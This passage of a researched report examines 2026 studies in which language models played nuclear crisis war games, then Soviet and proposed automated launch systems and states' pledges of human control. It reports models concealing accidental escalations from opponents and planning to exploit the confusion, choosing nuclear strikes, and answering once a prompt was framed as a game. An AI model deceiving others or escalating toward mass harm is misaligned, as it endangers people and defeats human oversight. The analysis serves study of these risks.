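Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model has 14 appearances because its game against itself counts twice.

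| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Limited nuclear strike (450 or above) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or above) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2, both by accident |

Nuclear escalation seldom made an opponent back down. After an action at 125 or above, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. Payne's essay on the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25% as the rate for nuclear strikes alone, but the paper puts that rate at 18% in one place and 14% in another.

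### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, although half of them ended well before the deadline because one side won outright. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models and reached level 450 in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games and reached level 450 in all eight. The median of its highest level in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

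In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It described using nuclear weapons as extremely dangerous, but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited strike and won.

There were few games, but luck is unlikely to explain this shift. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as one in six versus eight in eight would arise about 0.3% of the time, or 2% excluding the game GPT-5.2 played against itself.

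It is harder to know whether the deadline itself was responsible, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended games. In one, the leader's regime faced destruction. In another, success required "decisive nuclear action", according to the briefing. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline from those of the story. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. That would suggest the deadline was responsible, but the paper's list of open-ended games includes none with that scenario.

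These deadlines also differ from the one a president would face. GPT-5.2 had as much opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first, but it could no longer recover from a loss by waiting. The result is therefore better evidence about "now or never" situations than about decisions made in seven minutes.

### No concessions

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating action they took was returning to the start line, which they chose 45 times, about 7% of their moves.

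Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". The result depends partly on where the ladder puts zero, because most people would think a government had made a large concession if it pulled all its forces back to their pre-crisis positions. Players also had little reason to go below zero, since that meant losing territory and, according to several briefings, the country would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down.

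Real leaders hear similar warnings, but they can also trade concessions. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. The players in Payne's game could make public statements and conditional threats, but had no move for trading concessions.

### False warnings and accidents in the game

One of the seven scenarios resembles a false warning. The leader is told that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours, and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Both sides receive this briefing, so each is warned of an attack that the other has not yet chosen to make. The instructions therefore build in what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

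Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of one of these games. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to the start line. It wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the nuclear war it was trying to prevent. Claude later escalated and won. Two games are too few to show that either model handles warnings better, but they do show that the same alarming briefing can lead to different decisions.

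There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. The affected side was told what had happened and prompted to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression, and some models planned to exploit the misunderstanding. In one case, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this reputation to keep its gains.

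Staying silent about an accident could be an advantage in this game, because the side that had the accident usually gained territory and explaining it might have prompted a response. Governments can be reluctant to disclose accidents too, as India was when it took two days to admit its missile accident in 2022. Still, the models' silence suggests that software would need explicit instructions to disclose an accident.

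### Did the models use nuclear weapons in 95% of the games?

News coverage focused on the finding that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the war games. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) is typical, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

The paper uses 95% for two different things. According to its main results, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and actual nuclear use was less common. A later passage gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), repeats the first claim in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

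Both figures could be right, since each means 20 games out of 21. But the second counts every game in which a model reached 450 on the ladder, which ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. A game with such a threat would count even if nobody fired a weapon. The paper mentions three of these threats before anyone had used a weapon. Even if each came from a different game with no strike, that would leave 17 games with one.

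Accidents may account for some of the nuclear use. An accident that raises an action three rungs on the escalation ladder turns an order to move tactical weapons forward into a nuclear strike. The paper's totals do not separate accidents from choices, so they show that most of the games reached nuclear use, but not that the models chose it in 95% of them.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model reached 450 in no more than 11% of its actions. It would therefore be even more misleading to say that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a game has many turns, about 16 on average. If the chance is 11% on each turn, the chance of at least one such action in 16 turns is 1 − 0.89^16, or about 85%.

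The same critique gets its title from the three all-out wars. Gemini chose one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) and a campaign of tactical strikes (725), and the accident rule raised both to all-out war (1,000). Payne explains this several times in the paper, but still writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose Strategic Nuclear War".

In the campaign of tactical strikes, GPT-5.2 announced 725 and chose 725, but the paper presents this as a case in which it went further than it had announced, with a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000. Payne also contrasts GPT-5.2's willingness to reach 1,000 with Claude's steady ceiling of 850. But an accident of two rungs would have taken Claude from 850 to all-out war, so Claude avoided it partly by luck.

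### One decision instead of a whole game

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test that didn't involve winning a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

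In the escalation scenarios, models chose among five recommendations: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

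This looks far more cautious than Payne's tournament, partly because it counts decisions instead of games. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still well below what Payne found, so the tournament's rules and stories probably made a difference too.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

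The models' answers depended more on which country was deciding than on how the stakes were described. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But an adviser built on such a model could give different advice about identical events depending on the country. The nuclear share rose significantly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

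Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser might suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. In those cases they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. This suggests that the original options covered most of the answers the models would have given, although the sample was small.

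### The same question in Japanese

The other August study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's choice. It gave nine models the role of adviser to a country competing for a fictional resource. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, so retaliation was impossible. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. The study fixed nine rounds of history in advance, and each model chose only the last move.

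Launching guaranteed victory in all three versions. In the "desperate" version it was the only way to win, in the "balanced" version the sides were evenly matched, and in the "dominant" version the country was certain to win without launching. Each model answered each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

| Model and version | Launched in English | Launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
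| Claude Sonnet 4.6, desperate | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, balanced | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, dominant | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desperate | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, dominant | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, dominant | 100% | 97% |

The three Claude models and Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English, in at least some versions. The other five models launched most of the time in every language. Switching from English to another language did not always reduce launches. Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run of the dominant version, and Claude Opus launched in 30% of Portuguese runs of the balanced version, compared with none in English.

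In the dominant version, Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. This affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more weight to the victims, and that models absorb this in training. The models' reasoning fits this explanation. In the dominant version, Claude Sonnet used moral terms in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones. But nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Another Claude model translated the prompts, which might also have introduced differences, although Gemini Pro's similar result makes translation less likely to be the whole explanation.

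Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs when it had no instruction about reasoning, and in 93% when it was told to do all its analysis in English, the language it was presumably using anyway. This result has received less attention than others but may matter more for anyone testing these systems, because the added instruction doesn't mention war, weapons or winning.

### One model in three studies

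GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country with a time limit of 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 in 8 of 8 |
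| Touchent | Advise a country that must win and cannot suffer retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

Although these figures measure different things, they vary too much for any one of them to be treated as GPT-5.2's attitude to nuclear weapons. The model launched most readily in the study where launching had no consequences for its own side, and was most cautious when it had no score to maximise.

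The game format also affects the answers. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model that treats a prompt as a board game may reasonably play to win, so its answer is weak evidence of how it would respond if real cities were at stake. But a staff officer might also describe a real plan as an exercise, on purpose or out of habit, and the model might then answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

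Payne's scenarios have a related problem, because the leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev and the models were trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same briefings, so the history cannot have determined their moves. That is a good argument against the claim that they were simply repeating the past, but the briefings may still have made all three more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

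### Would people have been more careful?

None of the three studies had people play the same scenarios, so none of them can show that models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons. Other evidence offers only rough comparisons. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 wargames that American officials and military officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. The models in Payne's study were much less reluctant, but they gained territory automatically by choosing the more violent option, and the human players did not.

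In a 2026 experiment reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 31.6% of one group of American adults preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to continuing a ground war. A language model that recommends a nuclear strike in a hypothetical scenario may therefore be giving the same answer as some people would.

Payne suggests that the models may have treated tactical nuclear weapons as another step in escalation because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Alternatively, the human taboo against nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, because no great-power crisis has yet been severe enough to break it. Payne also notes that the models' training data include Cold War writing that treats tactical weapons as usable. Touchent's results fit the training-data explanation best, because a difference in emotion between humans and machines would not explain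 why the same model is more careful in Japanese.

### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help with decision support and will do so more in future (Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026)). This supporting role is a reason to study models, but it also limits what a tournament between them can show. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that Payne's study offers little insight into nuclear conflicts that humans control, although AI companies could use its findings to train their models better.

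A model's recommendation has no effect unless somebody accepts it. A commander can ask for alternatives, consult other people or ignore the software, and the earlier experiments on automation bias suggest that people often reject software's advice. But a model could also influence a decision without recommending a strike, for instance by describing an opponent's accident as deliberate, as Payne's models did.

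The unstable answers are a more immediate problem for decision support. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and something milder in the rest. An officer who asks once has a 20% chance of being advised to make the threat, with a fluent justification and no sign that the model usually gives different advice. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement but not show which answer was right.

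The studies therefore justify testing any such adviser as an armed force would use it, with the same instructions, documents and languages, and both with and without a deadline. They do not show how likely a language model is to recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. The percentages also apply only to the models tested, none of them newer than early 2026, and companies have since released more capable ones.

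The most useful missing experiment would compare the decisions of experienced officers working through the same crises, some with a model's advice and some without. Jensen and colleagues list a human baseline and studies of people working with models among the research still to be done.

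## Would a state hand the launch to a machine on purpose?

A government might automate a nuclear launch to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed everyone authorized to order it. The Soviet Union built at least part of a system for this purpose. A government might also automate a launch to make an opponent believe a threat that no sane leader would carry out. No state is known to have done so for this reason, but researchers have tested how people might react if one did.

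### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Perimeter, informally known as the Dead Hand, was meant to fire Soviet missiles if a nuclear attack wiped out the leadership in Moscow. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, worked on it. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he was told to perfect the troubled system after he showed that a radio signal could get out of a command post inside a mountain.

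Its main component was the command missile, a rocket that carried a radio transmitter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, outline how the system made its checks, and the interviews with Soviet officials in Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, describe the rockets. Together they suggest this sequence:

1. In a severe crisis, somebody at the centre switched the system on.
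2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, seismic shock, radiation and air pressure.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a more junior officer in a protected bunker.
5. The command missiles took off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles in their silos.

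In this version, people had to switch the system on, and an officer in a bunker then had to decide whether to fire. The officer would have known little except that there had been explosions and that contact with Moscow had been lost.

Perimeter reacted to explosions, not to warnings of approaching missiles, so the sunlight that caused Petrov's alarm in 1983 could not have set it off. It might even have made a false warning less dangerous, because a leader who doubted the warning could have switched Perimeter on and waited, confident that retaliation would follow if the missiles were real. But it would have been on only in a crisis, when a nuclear accident combined with a broken communications link could have looked like an attack.

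### Did the automatic part exist?

In 1992 and 1993, John Hines, a former US Army officer, asked four Soviet insiders about the Dead Hand. They disagreed about whether it could launch without the officer in the bunker.

| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | In place and fully automatic, but switched on only in a crisis |
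| Vitalii Kataev | Former adviser on strategic arms to the Communist Party's Central Committee | Working by the early 1980s; once the leadership unlocked it, sensors could launch the command missiles |
| Andrian Danilevich | Former General Staff strategist | First described it as built, then said the idea had been rejected as too dangerous |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he and his staff had designed it | Party officials approved it, but the General Staff turned it down and it was "never realized" |

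Surikov said the General Staff had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same man who had told Hines it existed.

Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems and Surikov claimed to be the designer, so both should have known whether anyone had built the system. Hines worked from notes for three of the four interviews. The fourth, with Danilevich, was on tape, but the transcript is marked "unclear" where he seems to say whether it had been built.

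The accounts conflict less if the witnesses were talking about different parts of the system. Kataev said the command missiles could take off either on an order from the centre or when the sensors triggered them. None of the four witnesses denied that the missiles existed, and Surikov denied only the automatic trigger. So the missiles were probably real, but it is much less certain that the system could launch with nobody in the bunker. West Hawaii Today calls the system "partially automatic", which fits this reading.

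Perimeter may still be in service. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a Russian news agency report that the system has been modernised. The report is based on an interview with a former chief of the missile forces' main staff. Even if it is correct, it would remain unclear how much of the system is automatic.

### The case for an American version

The United States had similar rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but somebody had to press a button to send them up. Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They argued that the American command system dates from a time when Soviet missiles had to fly from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave Washington time to react. Air University's copy of the article, *America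 Needs a Dead Hand*, lists hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI among the technologies that are removing this time. If a president could no longer make a considered decision and send out the order before the missiles arrived, an enemy might think a first strike could succeed.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024) returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They asked whether the command system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answered that nobody knows.

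The proposal met immediate opposition. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described it as giving AI control over the launch button and noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable, wrote in 2021 that a human should always be in the loop for targeting and using nuclear weapons.

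Lowther and McGiffin are right that warning times are shrinking. AI Frontiers also says that hypersonic gliders could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, though it considers automated launch a distraction from more realistic dangers. But a faster response is useful only if it comes before the warheads land, and a machine that fired that early would have to act on sensor warnings, including false alarms. A machine that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, would avoid most false alarms, but speed would not matter because it would need only to survive the attack.

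A state can also preserve its ability to retaliate in other ways. Danilevich told Hines that the Soviet Union came to rely on mobile missiles and submarines, and on several separate command centres that could each send the launch order. Planners thought that a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. The United States also has submarines, so its weak point is the link between them and someone with the authority to order a launch. More communications links and a clear line of succession would address that weakness without automating the decision.

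An automated system would also give hackers a new target. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran wargames in which some teams of officers, officials and academics could exploit a flaw in the enemy's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one scenario 11 to 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that believed it could switch off an American Dead Hand might be more willing to strike first, even though the system was meant to prevent such a strike.

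### Why giving up a choice can make a threat believable

A government that uses nuclear weapons against a country with a second-strike capability can expect retaliation, so its opponents may doubt it would use them over anything less than its own survival. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountaineers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe it, since both would die. But if the first moves towards the edge, either might slip, and the second may give in to end the danger.

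A small risk of nuclear war can be enough to make a government back down. Suppose it values the defence of an ally at 1 and puts the damage from a nuclear war at 1,000. It would do better to back down if standing firm added more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war. The side making the threat faces the same danger, so whichever side will tolerate more risk has the advantage.

Another method is for a state to remove its own ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Governments can make backing down harder by making public threats, putting forces on high alert or letting junior commanders fire, but a person still has to choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated system could remove more of that choice,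 because a computer would carry out the threat even if doing so had become irrational.

Such a threat only works if the opponent knows about it. Perimeter seems to have been a poor one, since Hines did not hear about the automatic trigger from Korobushin until December 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Soviet leaders were apparently more interested in ensuring retaliation than in frightening Washington.

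For the threat to work, the danger must also depend on what the opponent does. If a machine would fire only when NATO crossed a line, NATO could stay safe by not crossing it. If the machine might also fire by mistake, NATO would be in danger even if it gave in, so it would gain less by doing so. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could make automated threats more effective. That seems plausible only if giving in would persuade the other side to switch the machine off.

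### Would British politicians back down?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory on the British public and on members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons, and then one in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO disobeyed.

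In one form of this explicit threat, Putin had given the order to the Russian military. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the AI system was on.

Participants in the first public study were also told whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this detail from the later studies because a real system might include an override. Each member of the public read one version of the explicit threat, while the MPs read both in random order.

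| Automated threat compared with Putin's order | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

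Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first public study, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56% thought so for the explicit threats. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. MPs also took the explicit threats more seriously than the vague one, though the effect was smaller.

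Oddly, automation made MPs less willing to defy Putin but didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are guesses. The MPs also saw the two versions one after the other, which may have drawn their attention to the difference.

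In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) generalize too broadly when they say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first public study found both effects. The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to the people who would decide. Their answers show a modest effect on willingness to fight and no effect on belief in the threat.

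Nobody in these studies had allies to consult or intelligence to question. Past crises also offer little support for nuclear blackmail. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little sign that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves, although no state in those crises had announced an automated launch system.

### When would automation be worth the risk?

Suppose automation lowers the yearly probability of an enemy attack by a, and such an attack would cost the country L. Suppose also that the machine has a yearly probability q of launching by mistake, which would cost C. Automation pays only if

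a × L > q × C

If either event would mean an all-out nuclear war, L and C are about equal and the condition becomes a > q, which means the machine must prevent more wars than it starts. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year and automation cut it by a tenth, the machine would have to launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 30,000 years without a mistake. Keeping the machine off outside crises would lower q, but it would also be off during a surprise attack.

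Nobody knows the value of a. It depends on how likely the enemy already was to attack and whether the enemy believes the machine will work. It may be close to zero for a country whose submarines can already retaliate, but could be larger for one with a few vulnerable missiles and a leader who is easy to kill. Nobody knows q either, because engineers could estimate how often sensors fail but have no comparable way to estimate the chance of a successful hack or an unforeseen combination of faults in a crisis. C would be enormous, but a ruler who expects to die anyway may not give it much weight.

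Automation looks harder to justify for a state that wants to use it for coercion, because the state stands to gain less. Suppose the territory at stake is worth a thousandth of the loss from a nuclear war, and automation makes the opponent 9 percentage points more likely to give in. That figure is based on the MPs' result, but a change in MPs' opinions is not the same as a change in what a government does. The expected gain is then 0.09 × 1/1,000 of the loss from a war, so automation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than about 1 in 11,000.

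That limit has to cover correct launches as well as mistaken ones. A leader can still back down if the opponent defies the threat, but the machine will fire. If such launches led to war in 1% of crises, the expected loss would be more than a hundred times the gain.

### Would any leader give up the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine. Elected politicians trust their own judgement and could expect to lose office for proposing it. Authoritarian rulers would be even less willing. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that involved nuclear decisions.

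The essay adds the practical reason that armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets in conventional wars, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. It also cites the American defence act for 2025 and the 2024 agreement between the United States and China, which both favour human control of nuclear launches.

This argument is persuasive about leaders who expect to stay alive, but AI Frontiers does not discuss Perimeter, which was for use after their deaths. A leader who switches on such a system gives up no control while alive. Concentrated power may make automation more attractive, because if only one person can order a launch, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing that person. Leaders have also shared the power to launch before, though with people rather than machines. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised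 military commanders to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances.

The Soviet evidence also partly supports AI Frontiers. If Danilevich's second answer and Surikov's account are right, the General Staff refused to let sensors launch the missiles on their own. Danilevich attributed this to the danger of an accidental war, not to any leader's reluctance to share power.

AI Frontiers is more convincing about coercion, which would require leaders to give up the decision while they were still alive and might regret it. They might prefer to announce an automated system and secretly keep an off switch. An opponent who suspected this would take the threat less seriously, and a leader who had no off switch would find that hard to prove. In the Estonia experiment, respondents learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to judge whether Russian software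 had an override without being able to inspect it.

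## Does keeping a human in control prevent an unintended launch?

Human control stops a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but a person could still start one because a machine was wrong. That was the danger in most of the Cold War's false alarms. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control or endorsed it in principle, but their promises cover different things, and other countries have almost no way to check them.

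### What the nuclear states have promised

The broadest promise dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and over the steps that inform it and carry it out. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the joint paper never mentions AI. The omission may make the promise stronger, because the promise then applies to older software too, and no government can avoid it by arguing about what counts as AI.

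In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly that humans should control the launch decision itself. The table compares the main statements. All the wording except Bessent's comes from the Arms Control Association, which uses unofficial translations of the Russian statements.

| Who and when | Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
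| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | Execution |
| China, November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems |
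| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| United States, report to the 2026 NPT conference | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Information and execution |
| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
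| United States and China, November 2026, as Bessent described it | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | Major operations; nuclear weapons not named |

France's report to the 2026 conference repeated the 2022 promise. Britain also said in June 2022 that it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

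Russia has told the United Nations that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. These terms are vague, though Russia's own wording is the vaguest in the table.

### How much the wording covers

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan lists as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Biden and Xi's promise about "the decision" covers only decision-making. The 2022 wording also covers monitoring the situation and directing the forces, and probably planning. A program that sorts missile tracks or ranks strike options would therefore come under the 2022 promise but not Biden and Xi's.

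The broader wording is still open to interpretation. Each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical", and an officer who clicks "accept" on a computer's assessment is arguably "involved". The American wording has also changed. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. It restated this promise in October 2024 (Liang, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, 2024). In its 2026 report, the Trump administration wrote "in all cases" but no longer referred to "all actions". That may be only a change of style, but on a literal reading, it would be enough for one human to help prepare a briefing.

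Other countries have been slow to accept the broader version. The United States put it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it before launching the declaration that November. Allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion", according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 paper by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The wording returned in a statement from a September 2024 summit in South Korea. More than 60 countries endorsed the statement, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it, perhaps because it objects to the broader promise or because it dislikes a process that its rivals lead.

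### What did Trump and Xi agree?

President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

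Although Bessent's quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, the understanding probably covers a nuclear launch, since that is a major military action. But a human can be "involved" without being in control. Bessent also spoke of humans being involved in decisions that the AI "makes", which would be a weaker safeguard than having humans make the decisions.

The Chinese state news agency's account does not confirm the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but this is a proposal about AI in general. The only agreement in the report is to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes contrasting approaches, with Trump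 warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Leaders sometimes agree on things they don't announce, so Bessent may be right. But the 2024 agreement is better established because both governments published the same commitment.

### What American law requires

Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 states a policy but does not impose a ban. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, sets no penalty and no test that a system must pass. It also supports using AI to make early-warning networks more secure, provided that the military takes particular care.

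Several senators tried to go further in 2026. In March Elissa Slotkin proposed banning the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, so that the decision would stay with the president (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act*, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar ban in its draft defence act for 2027. It left out another senator's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

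A vote to begin debating the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on 8 December.

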